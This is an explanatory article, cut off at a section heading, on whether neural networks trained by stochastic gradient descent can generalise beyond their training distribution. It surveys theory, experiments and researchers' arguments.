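# Stochastic gradient descent and generalisation beyond the training distribution

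## How gradient descent trains a network, and the argument that it cannot reach beyond its data

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the procedure that trains nearly all modern neural networks, from image classifiers to the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. It changes a network in a very large number of small steps, each lowering the network's error on a few randomly chosen examples. The trained network usually does well on new examples of the same kind. People also use it on other kinds of examples. For example, a classifier trained on daylight photographs may be given one taken at night, or a language model trained on existing text may be given a problem nobody has written about. Researchers call success in such cases out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. Some of them argue that gradient descent cannot produce it and that the reported successes have another source. Others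 reply that the procedure, or the kind of network it trains, already favours rules that hold beyond the training data.

### The network, the loss and the update

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. If w stands for all the weights, f_w(x) is the network's output for the input x, and a different w gives a different function.

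Training starts from n examples, each an input x_i with a correct answer y_i. A loss function ℓ scores the mismatch between output and answer. For numerical predictions it is often the squared error, (f_w(x_i) − y_i)². For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. The training loss is the average over the examples:

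L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of this loss with respect to every weight. The loss rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, so the procedure steps the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The method is "stochastic" because it computes each gradient on a random batch of examples, which gives the full gradient on average and takes far less computation. The name "gradient descent" commonly also covers variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately.

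A network with a single weight, f_w(x) = wx, can be trained on a single example, x = 2 with the answer 6. At w = 1 the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope is 2(wx − y)x = −16, so a step with learning rate η = 0.05 moves w to 1.8, where the output is 3.6 and the error is 5.76. Further steps move w towards 3, where the error is zero. At w = 3 the network returns 30 for the input 10 because its designer chose a straight line through the origin. The function x + 4 fits the example just as well, but returns 14 for the input 10.

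### What a good test score promises

A low training loss is weak evidence that a network will do well on new examples, because a large network can fit its training data exactly, with zero error, by storing the answers. Engineers therefore set some examples aside before training and measure the trained network's error on them, which is called a held-out test. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes exact fits that are right at almost every new point, others that are only roughly right, and others that are wrong everywhere. The paper links the outcome to inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to get from finite data to one particular function.

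Statistical learning theory makes precise what the held-out test shows. Suppose that every example comes independently from one probability distribution P, the training distribution, and let R_P(f) be the error rate that the network f would have on an endless supply of examples from P. If the test uses m examples that played no part in training, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

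|held-out error − R_P(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence the gap is at most 1.4 percentage points, whatever the network looks like inside.

Predicting success from the training error is harder, since training chose the network to fit those very examples. The classical answer is to make the promise for every function the learner could have chosen. For a class of |F| functions, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them satisfy

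R_P(f) ≤ training error + √( (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

A small class of models gives a tight bound on the error rate. For a network with a million 32-bit weights and 60,000 training examples, the bound is about 13.6, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Such networks still often do well on the held-out test. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys the proposed explanations and finds that they all appeal to a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the training data perfectly. The classical theory had a notion of simplicity for whole classes of models and a proof that tied it to generalisation. The paper argues that the newer accounts use a different notion of simplicity and lack such a proof.

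Suppose a network trained on data from P is then given inputs from another distribution Q, and P could never produce a fraction α of them. Two classifiers could agree on every input P can produce, while one is always right on the unfamiliar inputs and the other always wrong. They would have the same training error, the same expected held-out error and the same R_P, but their error rates under Q would differ by α. No number of test examples from P would distinguish them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems written for mathematicians, notes that existing theory covers test data from the same distribution as the training data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) calls guaranteed extrapolation in deep learning an unsolved problem.

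### The sceptical argument

A missing guarantee does not yet mean that networks fail. The sceptics add reasons to expect failure, and put together their case has four premises:

1. The loss constrains the function only where there are data.
2. Nothing in gradient descent prefers, among the functions that fit the data, one that is right elsewhere.
3. The continuation that a network falls into by default is wrong for most tasks.
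4. Apparent successes come from structure that designers supplied, or from training data that already covered the test.

The conclusion is that gradient descent does not make a network correct on inputs unlike its training data, and that when a network is correct on such inputs, something else is the cause.

The premise about the loss follows from the formula, since L(w) contains the network's outputs only at x_1 to x_n. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* uses data on the interval from −π to π from two functions, the sine and its Taylor polynomial up to the ninth power. The two curves never differ by more than about 0.007 inside the interval, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. The paper proves that when noise in the data swamps the difference between such candidates, no test inside the training range can distinguish them.

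Training changes a network's outputs even on inputs far from the training data, because the same weights affect many outputs. A step on the single example x_i shifts the output at another input x by roughly −η ℓ′_i K(x, x_i). Here ℓ′_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the output at x_i, and K(x, x_i) = ∇f_w(x) · ∇f_w(x_i) measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. The output far from the data is therefore its random starting value plus the sum of these shifts. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses K to examine networks. In one experiment, a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, classified printed digits, with ten images of each digit. Accuracy was higher where the printed digits resembled the training digits as measured by K, and the paper concludes that the network mainly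 memorises and interpolates, that is, fills in between the examples it has seen. The test was small and covered only one change of style.

The side effects could still be good. The best-known statement of the premise that nothing in gradient descent favours good ones comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions) and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). Sutton argues that if only one rule solves all the problems a network has seen, gradient descent will find it, but he does not count this as generalisation because there was nothing else to find. If many rules solve them, and some carry over well to new cases and others badly, he sees nothing in the algorithm that makes it settle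 on a good one. Where networks do carry over well, he says "the researchers did it", by trying one design after another and keeping what worked.

Sutton uses "generalisation" broadly, to mean any influence, good or bad, that training in one situation has on behaviour in another. His main example is therefore catastrophic interference, in which training on something new ruins what the network could do before. In 1986, in *Two Problems with Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures for Networks*, he pointed out that the update rule makes its largest changes to weights with large slopes, which tend to belong to the units that are already most useful. New patterns therefore overwrite good features while idle units stay idle. This problem concerns keeping old skills, and a network without it could still go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Sutton's objection is to gradient descent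 on its own. On a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called forgetting "totally curable" if each weight has its own learned step size and gradient descent has a steady supply of new random units to test.

Most of the open disagreement concerns this second premise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains generalisation by soft inductive biases, which favour some functions without ruling any out. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) says that SGD in particular tends to find solutions that encode simple functions. A preference that comes from the training algorithm and not from an explicit term in the loss is called implicit bias. If it exists, Sutton's "nothing in the algorithms" is too strong as a general statement. A narrower version may still hold, because a preference for simple functions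 need not be a preference for correct ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* also cites studies in which that preference led networks to rely on features that were easy to use but stopped being reliable once the distribution changed. The choice of algorithm matters as well. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that plain gradient descent and Adam settled on different solutions to the same task, and that Adam's did better under certain shifts. Researchers also disagree about where the preference comes from. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) notes an emerging view that much of it comes from the architecture, the arrangement of units and layers, in which case the designers would deserve part of the credit after all.

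The default continuation is easiest to see in a ReLU network, which computes a function made of linear pieces. Training places the joints between these pieces where they help fit the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that there are no data beyond the edge of the training range to produce further joints, so the outermost pieces continue indefinitely. Suppose a network has fitted x² between −3 and 3, and its last piece has slope 6, the slope of x² at 3. At x = 10 it returns about 51, but the right answer is 100. The network performs the same operation on both sides of the edge, so nothing in its output indicates the error.

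In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (March 2026), Jeremy Howard, who built one of the first pre-trained language models in 2018, compared LLMs to a curve fitted to points on a page. Outside the area that the points cover, he said, such curves "disappear off into space in wild directions". He says he sees this several times a day in his own research, when a model that had been very clever suddenly fails to grasp basic facts. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) argues that current networks have fundamental limits outside the training regime, and suggests combining them with symbolic models. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* accepts that the default is often bad but treats it as something an engineer can change. It describes two models that have indistinguishable training loss and differ only in the feature map, a fixed transformation of the input before it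 enters the network. The choice of map affects how the function continues beyond the training data, though a sceptic will reply that a person had to make that choice.

That reply relies on the fourth premise, which for language models rests mostly on the data. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, has long held that LLMs only seem to reason because they have seen so many problems to match against. A chapter of his textbook, Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, argues more generally that real data lie on smooth, low-dimensional surfaces, that networks generalise by interpolating along them, and that dense coverage by the data matters more than a clever model. Howard applies this idea to a C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude wrote in the programming language Rust. Anthropic presented the compiler as written without access to existing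 compilers' source code. Howard thinks the model had seen a well-known compiler many times in training and translated it into Rust, and he takes some design oddities that the two compilers share as proof.

Patel pressed Sutton on this point. Models had gone from failing at addition to solving many kinds of Mathematical Olympiad problems, and coding models were getting better at choosing a good design among many that would run. Sutton answered that nobody knows what the models had seen before, so they are a poor way to do science. The coding example is harder for him because it has many solutions by construction, and he responded by repeating that nothing in the algorithm causes the good choice. Some people have become more willing to credit LLMs with general reasoning. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay that took Chollet's position seriously, was later updated to say that results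 from o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, should count significantly towards general reasoning in LLMs. That model had done much better on block-stacking puzzles, even when the experimenters disguised the wording.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, is often grouped with Sutton and Howard, but he makes a different claim. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, while another student does very well after 100 hours and goes on to the better career. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk from so little data, but it can hardly explain how they learn mathematics or programming, which are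 too recent. Sutskever therefore infers that people have a better way of learning. He thinks machines can have it too, and takes the human case as proof.

### "Cannot" and "no guarantee"

People use the same slogans for two different conclusions. The weak one is that a low training loss and a good held-out score give no assurance about inputs of another kind. This depends on little more than the first premise, and *Math for AI safety* states it in a form that most participants in the dispute could accept, namely that people currently observe which extrapolation gradient descent selects after the fact and do not predict it. The strong conclusion is that a network trained by gradient descent cannot be right on such inputs, except by luck or with help. This depends on the other three premises as well, and it does not follow from the absence of a guarantee.

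On whether LLMs can extrapolate outside the training distribution, Howard first says "No, they can't", then within a few minutes says of that type of mathematical model that "it can do it, but it won't do it well". Sutton accepts that networks sometimes generalise well but denies that gradient descent is the reason. Sutskever claims that models generalise worse than people, which would still hold even if models generalised tolerably.

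A single network that is reliably right far outside its training data would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. A defender of the strong claim can still reply that the data must have covered the case, and when the training set is the size of the internet, that reply is nearly always available. A commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a forum discussion of the interview, raises this objection, asking what is left outside the distribution if it includes everything anyone has written and whatever one can make by recombining it. After a failure, anyone can say that the question must have been too far from the data. The claim explains something only if its defenders can use it to predict which questions a network will get wrong.

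## What counts as interpolation, extrapolation and a new distribution

A sceptic who predicts that a network will fail outside its training data has to define "outside". Researchers define it in several ways, and whether a test counts as outside can depend on the definition used.

In geometry, "interpolation" means predicting inside the region that the data cover, but in much of learning theory it means fitting the training data exactly. A network can do either without the other. For example, it may fit its training data exactly and still be tested on inputs far from its training examples.

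### New inputs and changed rules

Let P(x) be the probability of each input, and P(y|x) the probability of each answer given that input. The network should learn P(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) distinguishes covariate shift, in which P(x) changes, from concept shift, in which P(y|x) changes. A new distribution can involve both.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the rule that links inputs to labels. It can be a density shift or a support shift. In a density shift, the same inputs appear at different frequencies. For example, a classifier may learn from photographs of which 10% show night scenes and then be tested on a collection in which half do. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. In a support shift, the new distribution produces inputs outside the support of the training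 distribution, as when the classifier learned only from daytime photographs and is then tested on night scenes.

For a density shift there is a guarantee. If the rule is unchanged and no input is more than c times as common under the new distribution Q as under the training distribution P, then

R_Q(f) ≤ c · R_P(f)

because each mistake can become at most c times as frequent. Night photographs became five times as common in the example, so a classifier with an error rate of 1% under P has at most 5% under Q. It reaches 5% if all its mistakes were on night photographs. With a support shift no finite c exists, and the guarantee disappears. It is also worth little when the original error is large, since ten times an error rate of 20% is no limit at all.

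A different kind of problem arises when the rule linking inputs to answers changes. Suppose that nine in ten people with flu have a cough, and one in ten people without it do. When 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, a coughing patient has a 50% chance of having it. In an epidemic, when half the patients have flu, the chance is 90%. The same symptom now calls for a different answer, so no function of the symptoms alone can give the right probability in both seasons. Failure here is therefore not evidence against gradient descent in particular.

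Whether the rule has changed can depend on what counts as the input. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* mentions an image classifier that failed to recognise cows on a beach because it had learned to look for grass. The correct label for a whole photograph had not changed, but the relation between background and label, which the classifier relied on, had changed.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also applies the geometric idea to whole distributions. For example, colour might match the label for 80% of the digits in one training set and 90% in another. Mixing the two sets can produce any match rate between 80% and 90%, which counts as interpolation. A test set with a 10% match rate lies outside all the mixtures, although all its digits and colours may appear in the training sets. The paper starts from the premise that no method can generalise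 to arbitrary new distributions, so every method must assume which changes might occur. The claim that networks "cannot generalise out of distribution" is therefore trivially true if it covers every possible change.

### The convex hull

The best-known geometric definition uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training inputs. A point z lies in the hull of x_1 to x_n if it is a weighted average of them:

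z = Σ λ_i x_i, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ λ_i = 1

The convex hull of a set of points on a line is the interval from the smallest value to the largest. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. An image is also a point, with one coordinate for each pixel value, so a 28 by 28 greyscale image is a point in 784 dimensions.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used this definition to argue against the idea that networks work well because they interpolate. They start from a theorem about N training points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, as d grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball lies in their convex hull tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 if N is above it. In 100 dimensions the threshold is about 1.1 × 10^13 points, roughly ten million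 times the size of the largest image dataset they examine.

The half of the theorem they need is correct, but passing the threshold is not enough to put new points inside the hull. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) cites a proof that for a ball, the hull fills most of the volume only at about d^(d/2) points, or 10^100 for d = 100. For a cube, it takes about 2.14^d points, or 10^33 for the same d. Both results hold in the limit of large d, so the figures for d = 100 show only the rough scale.

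Such numbers follow from a short calculation. If a point lies in the hull, every flat cut through it has training points on both sides. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of the volume lies beyond 99.3% of the radius, so a typical new point is very near the surface. A cut through that point, at right angles to the line from the centre, separates off a cap with less than one part in 10^93 of the volume. No realistic training set has a point in that cap, so the new point lies outside the hull. The correction therefore strengthens the case made by Balestriero and colleagues.

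Balestriero and colleagues tested how often test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images after a trained network has processed them. They passed about a million ImageNet training photographs and 100,000 test photographs through ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier already trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of these 512 dimensions, picked at random, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull. With 20 dimensions 26% did, and with 30 dimensions 1% did. A point outside the hull in 30 dimensions is also outside it in all 512, so at most about 1% of the test images could be inside the hull in the full space.

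Networks like this one classify new ImageNet photographs well, so being outside the hull does not imply failure. As a control, the same experiment used an untrained ResNet18 with random weights, and the shares of test images inside the hull were 91%, 30% and 3%. These are close to the trained network's shares, although only the trained network is useful for telling objects apart.

The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so the result does not show that networks can handle new kinds of input, although the paper's title might suggest it. Points from the ball in the theorem also fall outside the hull without any distribution shift, since they follow exactly the training distribution. An input can also lie inside the hull and still be unlike the training data. The pixel-by-pixel average of two training photographs is in the hull by definition, but it looks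 like a double exposure, and a collection of ordinary photographs may contain nothing similar.

Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reached similar conclusions slightly earlier. His *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that all the test data of standard image classifiers lie well outside the hull, whether measured in pixels, in wavelets (a description of an image by its detail at different scales) or in the networks' internal representations. His *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds the same in a learned space of only 64 dimensions, though he calls the extent of extrapolation significant yet limited. He concludes that success even on ordinary test images depends on how the training procedure shapes the function outside the hull, where the training data do not determine it.

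### Curved spaces and distance

An obvious objection to defining interpolation by the convex hull of the training points is that the hull is the wrong region. If two training points lie on a circle at 0 and 90 degrees, a test point at 45 degrees on the same circle is halfway between them along the arc but outside their hull, which is the straight chord joining them. Predicting at the test point is therefore interpolation in the angle but extrapolation in the two plane coordinates. Designers sometimes choose a feature map to turn extrapolation into interpolation in this way.

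Chollet's picture of data on low-dimensional surfaces, from the Manning textbook, has this form. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated the objection. In a simulation, they drew data from a one-dimensional curve winding through a high-dimensional space, and the number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of that space. When they drew data from a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it did not change the number needed. The number therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. This is right, but it answers the objection only if interpolation is measured in flat coordinates.

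In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) tried to find the curved coordinates. He trained small classifiers on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and examined their last hidden layer of 128 units. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the activity of these units into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, and fed the reconstructed activity back into the classifier. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the accuracy essentially unchanged. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images, and the better classifiers needed fewer dimensions.

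This evidence suggests that the networks interpolate in the space of their last hidden layer, but lying inside the hull of the training data there is only weak evidence that an input is of a familiar kind. By that layer, the network has nearly finished sorting the images into ten classes, and the number of dimensions was considered sufficient if the sorting still worked. The network would also map a picture of a shoe to a point in this space, possibly among the digits.

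The more useful part of Bonnasse-Gahot's study tests whether the hull or the distance to the nearest training image better predicts a correct answer. He could compare them with 16 numbers because about half the test images then fell inside the hull. Distance was the better predictor, and the effect of the hull was inconsistent across data sets and architectures. Models were more likely to misclassify an image inside the hull if it was far from any training image, and they were likely to be right about an image just outside the hull if it was close to one. The exception was a set of weak models on CIFAR-10, where some measures of distance gave a different pattern.

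Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) described this possibility earlier in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, which analysed 109 data sets, though they still expected points outside the hull to be harder in most practical cases. They also point out that the hull test becomes useless when the data have more dimensions than examples. The hull then has no thickness in some directions, so a new point will almost never fall in it. Distance measures don't fail in this way, but they also depend on the choice of space, since two images can be close in their pixels and far apart in a network's features.

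### Chollet's scale

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) grades generalisation by how much a situation differs from earlier ones. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every possible game. Local generalisation is handling new points from a known distribution, given dense enough examples, on one task or a fixed set of tasks, such as telling new pictures of cats from new pictures of dogs. Broad generalisation is handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a household robot that can make coffee in a random kitchen. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans and possibly other intelligent species had reached this level, and that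 arguably no AI system had reached even the broad level.

By this standard, classifying the ImageNet photographs that Balestriero and colleagues found outside the hull is ordinary local generalisation. The disagreement over whether networks "extrapolate" is therefore partly about what the word means, since both sides accept that the networks classify these photographs correctly.

Chollet's distinction between system-centric and developer-aware generalisation bears on Sutton's remark that "the researchers did it". System-centric generalisation means handling situations that the system has not met, while developer-aware generalisation means handling situations that its developers have not met either. An engineer who knows that a signal repeats can build the repetition into a network, which will then predict the signal correctly years ahead. This generalisation is only system-centric, because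 the engineer supplied the knowledge that the signal repeats. Chollet therefore wants test tasks to be unknown to the developers as well, a principle behind his ARC puzzles.

The scale matches what people usually mean by a new kind of problem better than the hull does. But it is qualitative and has no rule for when one task is "related" to another. Applying it also requires knowing what the system and its developers had already seen.

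### Programs at a known distance

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, used a setting small enough for this to be known. They listed arithmetic programs with one input x and up to six operators, drawn from the four basic operations, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. Removing duplicates and programs that gave no valid output left about 7 million. A transformer (the architecture behind LLMs) received 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden program and had to write a program that matched all of them. The models had between two and eight layers and were trained on a million such programs.

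The researchers placed every program on two maps. The syntactic map puts programs close together if their code has a similar structure, and the semantic map if the graphs of their outputs have a similar shape. A program can have close neighbours on one map and none on the other, because very different code can compute similar curves.

To study density shifts, Voigt and colleagues drew three training sets from the same stock of programs, with different frequencies. They spread the first evenly over the syntactic map and the second evenly over the semantic map. They sampled the third, "diverse" set evenly over groups of programs that compute the same function, so that both code and behaviour varied. They tested each model on problems drawn in all three ways. The table gives the share of problems the models solved at the first attempt.

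| Training set | Syntactic test | Semantic test | Diverse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 18.4% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Semantic | 10.6% | 30.5% | 9.9% |
| Diverse | 19.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |

The model trained on the semantic set lost about two thirds of its success rate when only the frequencies changed. The model trained on the diverse set lost almost none of its success rate, and on the syntactic test it did slightly better than the model whose training set matched that test.

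For support shifts, a boundary around the centre of each map enclosed 80% of the programs. The models were trained on programs inside the boundary and tested on unseen programs from both sides. On the semantic map, the success rate was 13.1% on both sides. On the syntactic map, it fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative loss of about 30%. With ten attempts per problem, the loss on the syntactic map was still about 27%.

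Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers can produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar code structures but struggle to produce unfamiliar structures. The figures support a penalty for new structure, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that such models cannot leave the support at all, since the models kept more than two thirds of their success rate. The worst density shift also reduced performance more than either support shift, so staying inside the support gave little protection. The same procedure found a large penalty on one map and none on the other, so whether a program counts as far away depends on which of its properties one measures.

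One weakness of the comparison is that programs far from the centre of the syntactic map may simply be harder, so some of the loss could come from difficulty rather than novelty. Training a model on the whole map and testing it on the same outer programs would help to separate the two. The range of programs is also narrow, since even the "outside" ones use the same few symbols and at most six operators. The models also answered directly, without the intermediate reasoning that current coding models write out first.

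Larger models did better everywhere, but the gain was log-linear, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor added a roughly fixed number of percentage points. The researchers interpret this as a basic limit of the architecture. But the relation held both inside and outside the boundary, so it shows that progress on these problems takes large increases in compute whether or not they require extrapolation. The gap between inside and outside on the syntactic map widened as compute grew, which is more telling about extrapolation.

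When the frequencies shifted, the problems that the models solved were again closer, on average, to a training program than the ones they failed. For the model trained on the diverse set, nearly every problem in the diverse test had close neighbours in the training data, and distance hardly distinguished the problems it solved from those it failed.

### When nobody can inspect the training data

None of these measurements is possible for a leading commercial model, because computing how far a test problem lies from the training data requires the data, which the model's makers usually keep secret. Voigt and colleagues cite evidence that problems from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard coding tests, overlap with training data, which inflates the scores. Newer tests use only problems published after a model's training cutoff. This prevents the training data from containing a copy of the problem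 itself, but a recent competition problem may be an old one with new names.

Publishing the training data would help only partly. Searching it for exact matches misses translations, paraphrases and solutions to equivalent problems, so one still needs a measure of similarity, and the result depends heavily on which measure one chooses. If Howard is right that Claude translated a known C compiler into Rust, the output was close to the training data in behaviour but further from it in code. The support of the training distribution is no easier to establish, because nobody has written down the probability distribution that internet text comes from, and a sentence missing from even a very large sample may still have had a nonzero probability.

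Voigt and colleagues suggest that the apparent reasoning of large models on coding tests is often interpolation between very densely packed examples, because almost every problem has a close neighbour in a corpus the size of the internet. This is plausible and fits how their small models behaved. But they say that no one can measure the distances between test problems and training examples for the large models, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Anyone who claims that those models extrapolate has the same difficulty, and has to argue from a problem's date or construction that the corpus contained nothing close to it.

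## Why training data alone cannot settle behaviour elsewhere

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that the loss constrains a network only where there are data. This is true of every fitting method, and several theorems make it precise. Other theorems give the assumptions a learner would need to overcome this limit.

### Two curves and a noisy sample

Suppose someone has n noisy measurements between −π and π and must decide whether the sine or its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, which nearly coincide there, produced them. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* derives a numerical limit on how well any procedure can do. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the two candidates over the training distribution, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which the proof takes to be Gaussian. In whichever of the two cases the procedure handles worse, its probability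 of picking the right candidate is at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.645) = 0.95. The bound applies to the worse of the two cases because a procedure that always returns "sine" is never wrong when the sine generated the data.

The proof is geometric. For n fixed inputs, each of the two candidates predicts n values, which form a point in n-dimensional space, and the measurements scatter around the true candidate's point. The best procedure picks the candidate whose point is nearer to the measurements, so it errs when noise moves them more than halfway towards the other point. The two points are about √n · ε apart, so the halfway mark is about √n · ε / (2σ) standard deviations away.

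With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the limit is Φ(0.25), or about 0.60, little better than a coin toss. A success rate of 95% would take at least 4,300 measurements. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is only about 0.0014 when the inputs are evenly spread, so reaching 95% with the same noise would take about 200,000 measurements. Training loss, held-out error and cross-validation (holding out a different part of the data in turn) all rely on the same measurements, so the limit applies to them too.

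More data would therefore eventually separate this pair, but no amount would separate the sine from a function that equals it up to π and then adds a steadily growing amount to it. For that pair ε is zero, so the limit stays at 0.5 for every n.

### One network, two feature maps

The best-known experiment in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* used noiseless values of the sine. The paper acknowledges that the proposition does not apply there, because exact measurements distinguish the two curves. The experiment shows how a network continues a curve when its data were in principle enough to rule out the rival curve.

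The network had five hidden layers of 256 units. It was trained on inputs between −π and π and tested on inputs between π and 3π. When it received the raw number x, its average error was 0.3% of the typical size of the sine inside the training range and 155.9% outside. An identical network that received the pair (sin x, cos x) had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside. The first network's output did not match the polynomial either, since its error measured against the polynomial was 100.6%. Its output followed a third curve that gradually levelled off.

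The feature map works because x and x − 2π give the same pair, so every test input to the second network lands on a part of the unit circle that the training inputs already covered. The second network's task is also much easier, since the first number in the pair is the value it has to predict. The feature map helps only if the sine is the true function. If the polynomial were the true continuation, the same predictions would be off by 99.8%.

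A feature map is thus an assumption about the world, and a pretrained model can contain a similar assumption in its weights. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9% without a feature map. Given data from the polynomial, it also continued them as a sine, with an error of 99.8%.

Correct features do not guarantee correct extrapolation. In another experiment, the target was x², with noisy training data between 1 and 2 and test data up to 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns this curve into a straight line. Outside the training range, a straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.2%, while a network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%. Unlike the circle, the logarithm leaves the test inputs beyond the training range, where the network's predictions departed from the line. The same thing happened with real planets.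 Kepler's third law makes the logarithm of a planet's orbital period a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and the star's mass. After training on planets within half the Earth-Sun distance of their stars, a linear fit predicted the periods of more distant planets with an error of 3.8%, against 60.9% for a network with the same inputs.

Even with the right features and a suitable model, the examples have to cover the feature space. On an artificial task with d periodic inputs, this took roughly 4^d examples, or about 65,000 for eight inputs. A partly correct map can do harm. When four inputs interacted, transforming only some of them gave errors between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 for transforming none. A map whose frequency was 10% too low had half the exact map's error on familiar inputs but about 30 times its error on unfamiliar ones, so choosing by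 held-out error on familiar inputs would have picked the wrong map.

A small amount of data from just outside the training range can settle such a choice. In 300 trials with four candidate maps for the sine, cross-validation picked the correct map 81.3% of the time, while comparing the candidates on points just outside the range picked it every time. That comparison requires the correct outputs for those points.

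Another experiment in the paper used medical images. A classifier learned to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and was then tested on slides from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently. Its score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.998 to 0.754. Converting all images to one standard set of stain colours, based on how dyes absorb light, raised it to 0.984. A simpler method, standardising the colour channels of each image, did about as well, at 0.987, so an assumption can be useful without being a detailed model of how the data arose.

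### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, are the most cited general argument for the first premise. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl has three yes-or-no properties (temperature, colour and smell), so there are eight kinds of bowl. A learner has tasted six and must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four ways to label those two bowls. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both bowls in one case, about one bowl in two cases, and about neither in the fourth. Its average error is therefore one half, as is that of a learner that always predicts the opposite of what the pattern suggests.

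This average gives every possible labelling the same weight. Critics objected early on that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because each untasted bowl remains a fair coin toss however many bowls one has tried. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he ever recommended the equal weighting as a description of the world. He argues that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on, and that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is making an assumption about those problems. He applies this even to cross-validation, since across all possible problems, choosing the candidate with the worst held-out results beats choosing the one with the best as often as it loses.

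Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has yet to justify the equal weighting, and they defend a weaker statement that doesn't depend on it. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. This shows that every such algorithm has an inductive bias, but not that all algorithms are equally good.

The original no free lunch theorem proves too much to be a good argument about new distributions, because its "unseen" inputs are all those missing from the training set, including new examples from the training distribution. If it showed that a classifier trained on daylight photographs must fail at night, it would also show that the classifier must fail on new daylight photographs, and classifiers regularly succeed on those. The theorem also requires an unrestricted family of functions, so it no longer applies once we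 make an assumption such as smoothness. The limit on telling the sine from the polynomial is harder to avoid, because both are smooth and that assumption doesn't rule out either.

### Inputs without answers from the new domain

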